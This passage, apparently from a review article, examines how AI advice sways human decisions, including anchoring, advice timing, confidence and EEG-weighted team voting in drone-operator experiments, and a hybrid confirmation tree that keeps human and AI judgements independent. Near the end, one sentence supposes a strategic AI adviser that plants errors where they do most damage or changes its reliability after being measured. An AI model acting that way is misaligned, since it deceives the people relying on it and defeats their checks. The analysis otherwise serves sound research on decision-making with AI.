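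With so few groups and only six wrong answers, this is weak evidence about the size of the benefit. The kind of task may explain why the two experiments had different results. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can often show the others why the chatbot's answer is wrong, but nobody can prove from a short profile that a defendant will not reoffend, so a group that disagrees can rely on little except the AI and each other's opinions.

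Quiz questions may be closer to logic puzzles in this respect, because a player who knows a relevant fact can tell the others. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), wrong AI advice led human quiz teams to give up a correct answer only 1.7% of the time, but the rate rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer.

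## When the advice arrives: before, during or after a person's own judgement

In the chatroom experiment on reoffending, every group's discussion opened with the AI's prediction. Many AI advisers also give their advice first. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* points out that search engines increasingly show AI summaries by default, and that software at work or school may display a recommendation before people have formed a view. Advice that comes first tends to become the starting point for a person's thinking. Someone who has already made a judgement can compare it with the advice and notice when the two disagree.

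### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first piece of information one receives, the anchor, and adjust too little away from it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to AI advice. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first plausible answer, which can be a reasonable way to save time.

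Their model describes a choice between two answers, A and B:

odds of A over B = (evidence)<sup>α</sup> × (advice)<sup>β</sup> × (prior expectation)<sup>γ</sup>

Each term in brackets is a ratio that measures how strongly one source favours A over B, and the exponents are the weights a person gives to the sources. Someone who weighs everything correctly has exponents of 1, and someone who anchors on the advice has a β greater than 1. Suppose a drone operator's view of an object favours "non-target" by 4 to 1, while a cue that is right 78% of the time favours "target" by about 3.5 to 1. With no prior expectation and correct weights, the operator narrowly chooses "non-target". If β rises to 1.5, the cue counts as 6.7 to 1 and the operator chooses "target" (own calculation).

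A person's own first judgement can become an anchor too. In the model it acts like a prior expectation, and giving it too much weight (γ above 1) is confirmation bias. Judging first could therefore protect people from wrong advice but also stop them from using correct advice.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. People said they found the reviews more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them, which makes them unlikely to correct fully for its influence. The task had no right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the summary made people's judgements worse.

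### Delay, a forced first answer and advice on request

Designers can use several methods to encourage people to form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. The system can delay the advice for a set time, but people may just wait instead of thinking. It can require people to commit to an answer before it shows the advice. It can also give advice only on request, but people may ask before they have thought about the problem. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who chose to consult the AI when it was wrong usually gave its answer.

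Answering first also lets people judge how sure they are before the advice arrives. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. With each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42%. For someone with an even chance of switching, one more point of confidence would lower that chance to about 37% (own calculation). Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that their pathologists relied less on the AI when they had been more confident alone. Relying less on the AI when confident helps only if people are more often right when they feel sure.

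### Drone operators with a fast or a slow cue

In the drone experiment *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (May 2026), Baker and colleagues tested delayed AI advice. Seventeen operators did the same task as in the 2025 experiment, in dim light. In three blocks, the marker's colour showed the AI's assessment at once and was right 78% of the time. In three other blocks, the colour appeared after about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. For the simulated teams, the researchers weighted each vote by the operator's response time. The last row of the table shows what eight independent people with equal votes would have achieved (own calculation).

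| | Instant cue, 78% reliable | Delayed cue, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, cue right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Eight-person teams, cue right | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Individuals, cue wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Eight-person teams, cue wrong | 74.1% | 100.0% |
| Eight independent equal votes, cue wrong | 50% | 73% |

Baker and colleagues attribute these differences to timing. In their view, the instant cue caused "blind compliance", while the delay let operators form an impression of the object that then conflicted with the wrong colour.

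That explanation is plausible, but the slow cue was also more reliable. Separating the effect of delay from that of reliability would require a slow cue that was right 78% of the time, or an instant one that was right 90% of the time. Higher reliability might have hidden part of the benefit of the delay, since people seem to make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems. On the other hand, the objects with a wrong slow cue may have been easier to recognise. The paper is also inconsistent about the lighting. One passage puts all six blocks in dim light, but another describes three of them as low-workload.

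Some operators may have answered before the slow cue appeared. In another of the drone experiments, operators working in dim light without advice took 1.40 seconds on average to respond. If the cue's delays were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds, a response at 1.40 seconds would have come before the cue, and so without advice, almost 30% of the time (own calculation).

Early answers are probably only part of the explanation. They could account for the whole difference between individuals when the cue was wrong. Suppose operators were right 77.55% of the time when they answered before the cue, as they were without advice, and 50.2% of the time when they answered after it. If about 40% of their answers came early, their accuracy would be 61.1%. But early answers would also have missed the benefit of correct cues. To reach the 90.3% in the table for correct cues, operators would have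 had to be right on almost 99% of the remaining trials, compared with 87.1% when a correct cue appeared at once (own calculation).

The team results are harder to explain. With an individual accuracy of 61.1%, six or seven of the 17 operators would have been wrong about an average object with a wrong slow cue, so some of the possible eight-person teams must have contained a wrong majority. If everyone had answered every time and each vote had counted equally, team accuracy could not have exceeded about 81% with the slow cue or 67% with the instant one, however the errors were distributed (own calculation). Both reported figures are higher.

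How late responses were scored may explain much of the gap. A miss (no answer within 2.5 seconds) lowers an individual's accuracy but may not have counted as a vote for the wrong answer. If one response in five was late and not counted as a vote, a group of eight independent people would be right about 74% of the time after a wrong instant cue and 92% after a wrong slow one (own calculation). Weighting votes by response time could have raised group accuracy further if it gave misled operators less influence. These explanations are inferences about the method, not findings of the experiment.

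The perfect score also rests on very few trials. Each kind of cue had 150 trials, and the cue was wrong in only about 33 of the instant ones and 15 of the slow ones (own calculation). A team whose true accuracy was 82% would get all 15 right about one time in twenty. A delay may well have helped these operators, but experiments that hold the AI's reliability constant are a better guide to how much timing matters.

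### The same advice, before or after a first answer

In their second experiment with the alien-medicine puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues compared showing the AI's advice with the puzzle to showing it after people had given a first answer. The last column of the table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's when the AI had not recommended the best medicine.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Agreement with inferior or wrong advice |
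|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice with the puzzle | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| No timer, answer first | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Timer, advice with the puzzle | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Timer, answer first | 55 | 76% | 44% |

Without a timer, it made little difference whether people answered before seeing the advice or saw it immediately. With a timer, people who had to answer first agreed with inferior or wrong advice less often (p = 0.04), but they took 14 seconds longer over each puzzle and were not significantly more accurate. In a 20-minute session, they would finish about 22 puzzles, compared with 29 for people who saw the advice immediately (own calculation). The value of answering first depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and what happens to the cases that nobody reaches.

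Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice may help some more than others. Swaroop and colleagues separately analysed people who often agreed with the AI's poor recommendations. On hard puzzles with a timer, these people scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. The others were about equally accurate either way on hard puzzles, and faster when they saw the advice at once. This analysis was exploratory, so another experiment would need to confirm the result. In principle, though, a system could track how someone uses its advice and ask for a first answer only when that person seems likely to benefit.

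### More time to move away from the advice

If advice has to come first, extra time may still reduce its influence. Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. They showed participants an AI's prediction from the start and told them that the AI was 85% accurate. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, and participants had a good chance of recognising the error. People rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time at every time limit. The extra time seems to have helped mainly where people had a reason to disagree, although each person saw only two false predictions at each time limit.

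Giving everyone more time on every case slows the work, so the researchers tested giving extra time only when the AI's confidence was low. In this second experiment, with 479 people, one group had 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 seconds for the rest. Another group had the same time limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI's confidence was low and its advice was wrong, accuracy was 37.5% with the extra time alone and 43.8% when people also saw the AI's confidence. It was about 36% in two groups whose time limits did not depend on the AI's confidence.

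The extra time therefore had little effect unless people knew why they had it. The experiment had no group that saw only the confidence label, so the label might have helped even without the extra time. Overall accuracy was about the same in all four groups, between 61.0% and 61.9%.

A fifth group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds for every case. It was right on 61.8% of the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, about 18 percentage points more than the best group with AI advice (own calculation). People who saw the AI's prediction did much worse on these cases even when they had the same 25 seconds and a warning that the AI's confidence was low.

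Time pressure can also make people stick to their own first answer, as in the experiment by Cao and others. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares that result with the one from Rastogi and colleagues. With less time, people moved less from whatever came first, which was their own judgement in Cao's experiment and the AI's prediction in Rastogi's.

### When good advice comes too late

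Mastrianni and colleagues tested late advice on 35 clinicians trained to treat severe injuries. The clinicians watched simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A narrator described each case for about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish. In half the cases, AI recommendations appeared when the narration ended. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

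In 134 of 408 decisions, clinicians answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. When they had the right answer and then saw a wrong recommendation, they switched to the wrong answer in only 2 of 31 decisions. When they had the wrong answer and saw a correct recommendation, they corrected it in 15 of 66 (own calculation), leaving 51 mistakes uncorrected. Clinicians were still more accurate with the recommendations than without any AI support. One emergency physician valued even wrong recommendations "because it forces me to stop and think", while a surgeon found the disagreement unsettling.

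Nobody made these clinicians answer first, and no group saw the recommendations early. A randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, did compare the two orders. Seventy doctors worked through complex written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some could use the AI from the start, while others assessed each case with ordinary reference tools before pasting their answers into the AI for a second opinion. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could have been due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion.

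Doctors who used the AI first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and the patient's next steps than doctors who answered first (p = 0.026). The AI alone did at least as well as the doctors in either group, so answering first mostly led doctors to defend their own answers against good advice. The advice contained no planted errors, and the result might have been different if it had.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's second opinion was not fully independent. They had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis. A second opinion obtained this way may partly repeat the doctor's own. A system could avoid this by generating its assessment before it receives the doctor's answers and showing it only afterwards.

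When deadlines are short, getting access to AI only late in a task can be worse than having no AI at all. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to decide whether a city should accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution the company had caused. Participants read seven documents and wrote an essay justifying their decision. Some could use a chatbot only in the first third of the task, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents.

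| Access to the chatbot | Essay score after 10 minutes | Essay score after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start did significantly better than those who had it at the end, many of whom said they could not use it effectively. With 30 minutes, those who had it at the end did better, but the differences between individual groups were no longer statistically significant. Given more time, people who began with the chatbot added hardly any arguments of their own, while those who began alone added about two. Late access also made essays less one-sided than no access, because some people used the chatbot to find arguments against their own position.

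## What misled people still know: confidence ratings and brain signals

Someone who follows wrong advice may still have doubts about it. If those doubts contain evidence of the right answer, a team could use them even when most of its members have voted for the wrong answer. The simplest way to detect such doubts is to ask people how sure they are. The drone researchers did this and also looked for evidence in their operators' brain activity.

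### Counting confident votes for more

Confidence weighting counts each vote in proportion to the voter's stated confidence. Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017), in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, give the rule for a choice between two answers:

team decision = sign of (w<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>)

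Here d is +1 if a person votes for one answer and −1 if they vote for the other, and w is the weight of their vote. If every weight is 1, the rule is an ordinary majority vote.

Suppose one drone operator correctly answers "target" with a confidence of 90 out of 100, while two others answer "non-target" with confidences of 30 and 40. A majority vote gives "non-target". Weighting each answer by confidence gives 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive, so the team answers "target". But if a wrong cue raises the other two operators' ratings to 60 and 70, the sum becomes −0.4 and the team wrongly answers "non-target".

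Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, point out that weighting votes by confidence is most useful for breaking ties and for letting a confident minority overrule a hesitant majority. Both uses depend on people being more confident when they are right. Confidence is often only weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship can reverse when incompetent people are very sure of themselves.

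### Turning brain activity into a weight

EEG tracks changes in brain activity within thousandths of a second, but each electrode on the scalp picks up signals from a great many brain cells at once, along with eye movements and muscle tension. This makes a single recording very noisy, so researchers look for patterns in it with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples.

*Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (2019) describes several ways to combine recordings from a group. Researchers can average the raw signals, feed everyone's measurements into one classifier, or use a separate classifier for each person and combine the outputs in a vote. Several studies have found that voting works best, and the drone researchers used it too.

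Pressing a button is a more reliable way to record a person's answer than having a classifier read it from the EEG. Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in which people told faces from cars. People pressing buttons were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 78% for a system that combined six people's brain signals and 65% for one that used a single person's. Poli and colleagues therefore let people answer by hand and used EEG and response times only to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. In their own test, ten people judged whether two briefly shown sets of shapes matched. Weighting the answers by these estimates made simulated groups significantly more accurate than majority voting did.

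In the 2025 drone experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each operator to distinguish correct answers from mistakes using EEG. They took the signal from 0.2 seconds before the coloured marker appeared to 0.8 seconds after it, and measured its size and variability at each electrode and its strength in several frequency bands. For each trial, the classifier predicted whether the operator was right and gave a score for how clearly the signal fell on one side of the boundary between correct answers and mistakes. The researchers converted this score into a weight between 0 and 1. When there are only two possible answers, a prediction that the operator is wrong counts as a vote for the other answer.

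### How the drone teams did when the cue was wrong

The table shows how often simulated eight-person teams were right in dim light when the AI's colour was wrong.

| Method | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% |
| Confidence weighting | 54.4% |
| Brain signals mixed with people's own votes (two versions) | 59.7% and 63.2% |
| Brain-signal weighting | 68.3% |
| Best individual in each team | 82.6% |

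Weighting votes by confidence added about 12 points, so the confidence ratings evidently contained some information that the votes did not. But they contained little, since the correlation between confidence and correctness on these trials was 0.158 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If the ratings followed a bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the ratings contained no information (own calculation).

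Overturning a wrong majority is also harder than breaking a tie. If three of eight operators are right, their average confidence must be more than five thirds that of the other five to outweigh them, for example 85 against 50.

Brain-signal weighting did better, but still fell 14 points short of the best individual. The comparison also rests on only about 25 objects with a wrong cue. Brain-signal weighting's lead over majority voting is equivalent to about six of those objects, and its lead over confidence weighting to three or four (own calculation).

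Gains were smaller in the May 2026 experiment, which compared a fast cue with a slower, more reliable one. Baker and colleagues split each person's weight equally between their own vote and the classifier's. When the fast cue was wrong, this raised the accuracy of eight-person teams from 74.15% to 81.77% (about 7.6 points). When the slow cue was wrong, it raised the accuracy of four-person teams from 85.85% to 92.79% (about 6.9 points). Eight-person teams with the slow cue were already 100% accurate, so brain signals could not improve their accuracy.

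Those gains are relative to teams that weighted votes by response time, with faster answers counting for more. The researchers found in their next experiment that this rule can work poorly when people disagree. Because the comparison teams' votes were not weighted by confidence, the gains are not evidence that EEG adds anything to asking people how sure they are. The gains also correspond to only two or three objects with a wrong fast cue and about one with a wrong slow cue (own calculation). The 2025 and May 2026 papers report the same number of participants, average age and number of women, so the second experiment may not independently confirm the first.

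### The argument for a hidden correct signal

Baker and colleagues see these results as evidence that the brain can hold the right answer while the person gives the wrong one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An operator's visual system registers what the object really is, even when the cue is wrong.
2. The operator gives in to the cue later, when choosing a response.
3. A classifier can detect the earlier stage, before the cue has influenced it.

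Operators could probably have recognised many of the objects they got wrong. Without advice, people in the September 2026 experiment were right 77.55% of the time in dim light, compared with 43.5% for the 2025 operators when the cue was wrong. If the two groups were equally able and the objects equally hard, about 60% of the 2025 operators' mistakes were on objects they would have identified correctly alone (own calculation). For the other 40%, they may never have had a correct impression. Even an operator who could recognise an object alone may not have done so with the cue on the screen, because someone who sees a red marker may stop examining the object.

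It is also unclear whether operators saw the object correctly before they gave in. Baker and colleagues note that operators could spot an object before the marker appeared, which would have given them time to start judging it for themselves. But in the 2025 experiment, the colour appeared together with the marker. The cue may have influenced how people interpreted a dark shape from then on, as in the model by Rastogi and colleagues, where advice and evidence combine in a single judgement. In that case, most of the EEG would have been recorded after the cue had already influenced them.

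When the slow cue was wrong, the classifier used only brain activity from before the advice, so this cue doesn't offer a better test. The EEG recording it used ended 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, and the colour took at least 0.9 seconds to arrive. The classifier classified 75.8% of the objects correctly in these cases, close to the accuracy of people without advice.

This method could help recover a judgement that the AI has not influenced, but asking people to answer before the colour appears might do the same without an EEG cap. The method cannot show that people still hold evidence of the right answer after an AI has misled them. Baker and colleagues also say that it captured the conflict between the operator's impression and the late, wrong colour, but it could not have done so if the recording ended before the colour appeared.

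### Problems with the classifiers

A fair test of a classifier uses examples outside its training data, because it may have partly memorized the answers to the examples it was trained on. In the 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues applied each operator's classifier to all of that operator's trials, apparently including those used to train it. They also balanced the training examples by discarding surplus correct answers. This method normally keeps every mistake, so the classifier had probably been trained on the mistakes it was supposed to catch.

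An earlier version of the paper reported 98% accuracy for brain-signal weighting when the cue was wrong. In that version, the researchers chose the most useful EEG measurements before they divided the data for testing, so information from the test trials could leak into the classifier. For the revised version, they used only the training trials to choose the measurements, and accuracy was 68.3%. This change probably explains at least part of the drop, and the remaining overlap between training and test trials may still make 68.3% too high.

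The earlier version also reported that the classifier's score had almost no correlation with correctness (0.017), while people's confidence ratings had a weak one (0.194). Baker and colleagues took the difference as a sign that the brain signal was separate from people's misled sense of certainty. But a score unrelated to correctness is no use as a weight, so any benefit must have come from the classifier's verdicts.

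The 2025 paper is inconsistent about which brain signals helped. Its text emphasises electrodes at the front and side of the head and over the area that controls movement, and interprets their signals as signs of mental effort. A table instead points to the back of the head, where the brain processes vision, about 0.27 seconds after the marker appeared. The text would suggest that the classifier detected a struggle over the decision, and the table that it detected something about perception. Signals recorded at the front of the head could also come from the eyes or face. In the May 2026 experiment, the researchers left out the frontal electrodes to reduce this contamination.

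That experiment avoided the most obvious problem by testing the classifier on trials it had not learned from. But for each operator, the researchers tried several combinations of session phase (early, middle or late) and upper limit on response time, and kept the one that made the EEG patterns for targets and non-targets easiest to separate. If they used the test trials to make this choice, the results would be inflated. A classifier that guessed at random in twelve separate batches of 50 trials would be right about 61.5% of the time in its best batch (own calculation). The actual combinations overlapped, so the effect was probably smaller.

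With the fast cue, the method mostly selected short limits, such as 0.8 seconds. Baker and colleagues say this captured what people saw before they gave in to the cue. But anyone who answered within 0.8 seconds pressed the button while the EEG segment was still running, so the classifier could have used brain activity from the movement.

The hidden signal may still exist. A better test would be to train a classifier on trials without AI advice, then apply it unchanged to new trials in which people followed a wrong cue. If it still identified the objects correctly, that would be much stronger evidence that the brain had registered what they were.

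### Confidence did better on tied votes

The September 2026 experiment used a more careful method. Baker and colleagues tested each of the 23 participants with a classifier trained only on other people's data. They used EEG from 0.3 seconds after the marker appeared until 0.1 seconds before the person's response, so the button press could not affect the result. The most useful signals came from the back of the head, as expected if the classifier was detecting something about perception.

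In dim light, the classifier correctly labelled 61.4% of answers as right or wrong. It identified 64.8% of the correct answers but only 46.3% of the mistakes. About 28% of the answers it labelled wrong were actually wrong, compared with 22% of all answers (own calculation).

The researchers found that 61.4% was clearly above the chance level of 50% (p = 0.0014). But 50% is too easy a standard because most answers were correct. Labelling answers at random, while marking the same share correct as the classifier did, would be right about 57% of the time. Labelling every answer correct would be right almost 78% of the time (own calculation). The classifier seems to have picked up a real but weak signal.

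Weak signals can still help a team if it combines enough of them. Majority voting was already very accurate in the larger simulated teams, so Baker and colleagues looked at votes that were tied or within one vote of a tie. In dim light, weighting these votes by brain signals gave the right answer 57.2% of the time in teams of two and 88.2% in teams of sixteen, while unweighted votes were right about half the time.

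The result for pairs is roughly what the classifier's accuracy would predict. For sixteen people, independent signals of the same quality would give about 72% (own calculation), compared with the 88% reported. One possible explanation is that sixteen people split evenly on only a few objects, so the weights could have favoured the right answer on most of them by luck. Another is that people disagreed more often about targets than non-targets. Any tendency of the weights to favour "target" would then have helped on tied votes, even if the classifier's output was unrelated to who was right.

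Weighting votes by confidence did better still, reaching 99.4% with sixteen people. Operators under high workload therefore had a good sense of which answers to trust. Response time was a poor guide on these tied votes. Correct answers took longer than wrong ones (1.55 seconds compared with 1.47), although faster answers were more often correct across the whole experiment. Adding response times to the brain signals did not help.

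In daylight, the accuracy of brain-signal weighting on tied votes fell to around 10% with eight people, while confidence weighting reached 94.3%. People made so few mistakes in daylight that the classifier had little to learn from, and it recognised only 12.3% of them. Uninformative weights should settle ties correctly about half the time, so the brain-signal weights consistently favoured the wrong side on these votes. A system that relied on brain signals would need a way to detect when to stop using them.

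Baker and colleagues argue that brain signals still have an advantage because they are available before a person responds, whereas a confidence rating comes afterwards. That could matter when a team has only seconds to act. But the team cannot weight a vote until someone has cast it. The experiment also used the time of each button press to decide where the EEG recording should end, and a live system would not have that time in advance. The method could still save the time people spend rating their confidence, which was capped at four seconds in the polar-bear experiment described below.

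### Why the two findings can both be true

Brain signals did better than confidence in the 2025 experiment, but confidence did better in the September 2026 one. The later experiment does not simply overturn the earlier one, because its task had no AI advice and it did not separate trials with right and wrong cues. When people have only the object to go on, a clear view makes them both more accurate and more confident. A wrong cue can break this link between confidence and accuracy by making a person confident for a bad reason.

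In September the researchers looked at close votes, where a small difference in confidence can decide the result, whereas the 2025 figures include all trials with a wrong cue. On many of those trials, most of the team was wrong. Confidence weighting might work well when people honestly disagree about a dark object, but badly when an AI has misled everyone in the same direction.

To compare the methods properly, researchers would need to test the September classifier on trials with right cues and trials with wrong cues, and report the two sets of results separately. In the earlier version of the 2025 paper, brain-weighted teams of eight scored about 89% when the cue was right, ten points below a majority vote (own calculation).

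### Earlier experiments and a test with live pairs

In most earlier experiments, people worked alone and received no misleading advice, and researchers grouped them into teams afterwards. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave ten people two tasks in which they decided whether figures in dark video scenes wore helmets or caps. Individuals were right about 80% of the time in the first task and 86% in the second. In both tasks, weighting votes by EEG, response time and stated confidence together was more accurate than majority voting in groups of two to eight. It was also more accurate than weighting by response time and confidence alone, at every group size in the first task but only at some sizes in the second. EEG can therefore add information to confidence ratings, though it can't replace them.

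But poor visibility weakens the signal. In *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Human Interest Detection in Complex and Dynamic Settings*, Solon, Gordon and colleagues (2018) averaged classifier scores from 16 people who watched a video of a virtual town and looked for possible threats. A moment that showed a threat or a similar-looking harmless item scored higher than a moment that showed neither about 87% of the time in clear conditions, but only 77% in fog. The researchers had trained the classifier on other people doing other tasks, which would make such a system easier to use in the field.

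Other researchers have estimated confidence from EEG for teams that include machines. In *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition*, Zhou and Liao (2022) used brain signals to predict whether people would report a hazard and how sure they were. They set the confidence levels partly through numerical simulations. Valeriani, O’Flynn and colleagues (2022) described a system in the *Journal of Neural Engineering* to help people and an artificial agent assess danger zones together.

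Valeriani and colleagues came closest to testing live teams in an experiment with seven pairs of people. Each person saw a picture of penguins for a quarter of a second, decided whether it also contained a polar bear, and rated their confidence. The partners, in separate rooms, then saw each other's answers and ratings and answered again. In another experiment, ten people did the same task alone.

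The pairs got 33.7% of their first answers wrong, compared with 22.6% for people working alone. They gave these answers before seeing their partner's answer to the same picture, so any harm must have come from earlier exchanges or from knowing that another was coming. Their second answers were no better. The two experiments used different people and there were only seven pairs, so some of the difference may be due to who took part.

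People who worked alone gave clearly higher confidence ratings when they were right, but in the pairs this link was weak and could have been due to chance (p = 0.052). An estimate based on EEG and response time still distinguished correct answers from mistakes in both experiments. When the researchers used this estimate to weight the pairs' votes, the pairs did better on average than with majority voting or confidence weighting, but the advantage was significant only when the researchers combined the pairs into larger groups afterwards.

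This partly supports the idea that brain signals can remain informative when stated confidence does not. But the participants were influenced by another person, not an AI, and the pairs never received a decision weighted by brain signals while they worked. Researchers have begun to record EEG from remote teams. Micek, Warnke and colleagues (2026) did so to study a team's engagement and interaction, not to weight its members' votes.

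## Keeping human judgements independent of the AI

A person's judgement is independent of an AI adviser if the person makes it without seeing the AI's answer. People can work separately and still not be independent of the AI. The operators in the 2025 drone experiment worked alone, but they had all seen the same coloured marker before they voted. People who answer first and then see the advice make an independent judgement, but they may abandon it before the final decision. A team can avoid this by recording the human and AI answers separately and combining them by a fixed rule, so that the AI contributes to the decision without influencing the human judgements.

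People and the AI can make the same mistakes even when they judge independently, because a case that is hard for people may also be hard for the AI. How well independence protects a team depends largely on how often this happens.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

One such rule is the hybrid confirmation tree, which works as follows:

1. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
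2. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgement is final.

For example, if a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the AI classifies it as cancer, a second dermatologist examines it and decides. When there are only two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree. At least one person has always chosen the final answer independently of the AI.

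Berger and colleagues tested the tree in *Beyond AI advice*, using the same ten datasets as for their follow rates. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer (two datasets), classifying growths in the bowel (two), judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and spotting fake hotel reviews, faked videos, false headlines and offenders likely to be rearrested. The datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

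The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, although one passage in the paper gives the lower figure as 22%. In 16 further comparisons where the AI also explained its advice, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The last three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgement was little better than chance.

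How well the tree works depends on the second person's skill. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers in the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice. When a high performer broke the ties, low performers did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice, and even high performers did 5.6 points better. When a low performer broke the ties, every group did slightly worse than with advice. An organisation with only a few experts could therefore save them for the disputed cases.

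These trees were simulated teams, so the tiebreakers did not know that a case was in dispute. In practice they would know, because they would see only disputed cases. They might then take more care or try to guess the AI's answer.

### The tree does worse when the AI is wrong

Accuracy rose on average, but there was a large loss on the cases where the AI was wrong. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the tree's accuracy and that of people working with and without advice.

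| Tree compared with | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the AI's advice | +10.4 | −11.9 |
| People without AI | +15.9 | −17.2 |

The loss arises because a wrong AI still has a vote. If the first person makes the same mistake, the tree accepts it at once and nobody else looks at the case. If the first person is right, the second must be right too. Suppose people's errors are independent. With p as one person's accuracy alone and f as the follow rate for wrong advice:

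tree's accuracy when the AI is wrong = p × p = p²

advised person's accuracy when the AI is wrong = p × (1 − f)

In both formulas, the first person has to start with the right answer. When the AI is wrong, the tree therefore does better than advice only if tiebreakers find that answer more often than advised people keep it. In the pooled data, tiebreakers were right in 47% of these disputes, while advised people rejected the wrong advice in 80%.

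People who already have the right answer to a difficult case may have noticed something that most others would miss. They can still rely on it if they see the AI's advice, but in the tree, the decision passes to someone who may not have noticed it.

The same mechanism helps when the AI is right and the first person is wrong:

tree's accuracy when the AI is right = p + (1 − p) × p

Tiebreakers agreed with the AI in 71% of these disputes, while people who saw the AI's advice accepted its correction in only 34%. This benefit outweighed the loss because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

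The tree would lose its advantage over advice if the AI were wrong often enough. With r as the AI's reliability, the gain and the loss cancel out when:

r × 10.4 = (1 − r) × 11.9

r = 11.9 / (10.4 + 11.9) ≈ 0.53

Showing people the advice would give better results than the tree if the AI's reliability were below about 53% (own calculation). This threshold is rough. The paper's figures for disputed cases imply a larger loss when the AI is wrong, about 19 points, which would put the threshold near 65% (own calculation). The threshold also varies between tasks. In the headlines dataset, the AI was right only 52% of the time, but the tree was three points more accurate than showing the advice, though that difference could be due to chance.

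The break-even also assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. At 77% reliability, the tree prevents about 8.0 mistakes per 100 decisions when the AI is right and adds about 2.7 when it is wrong. To cancel the benefit, the added mistakes would have to be about three times as harmful as the prevented ones (own calculation). This could happen if someone planted the errors where they do the most damage. A strategic adviser could also change its reliability after a team has measured it.

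### When wrong advice is hard to resist

The drone operators seem to have found wrong advice much harder to resist than the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets. If the operators with and without a cue were equally skilled and saw equally hard objects, the wrong cue in 2025 turned about 44% of otherwise correct judgements in dim light into errors (own calculation).

The table compares four ways of deciding when the AI is wrong. Each row assumes a different level of accuracy for people without advice, and all rows assume that people's errors are independent (own calculation).

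| Accuracy of one person alone | Advised person, 20% follow rate | Advised person, 44% follow rate | Tree | Three people voting without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 35% |
| 60% | 48% | 34% | 36% | 65% |
| 78% (drone task, dim light) | 62% | 44% | 61% | 88% |
| 94% (drone task, daylight) | 75% | 53% | 88% | 99% |

With a 20% follow rate, the tree beats advice only on cases that people get right alone more than 80% of the time. With a 44% follow rate, that threshold falls to 56%. A wrong AI can therefore harm the tree less than it harms advice, reversing the earlier result, when people could solve the case alone but find the advice hard to resist. In dim light, the tree would be right about 61% of the time with a wrong cue, compared with 42.6% for a majority vote of eight operators who had seen the cue.

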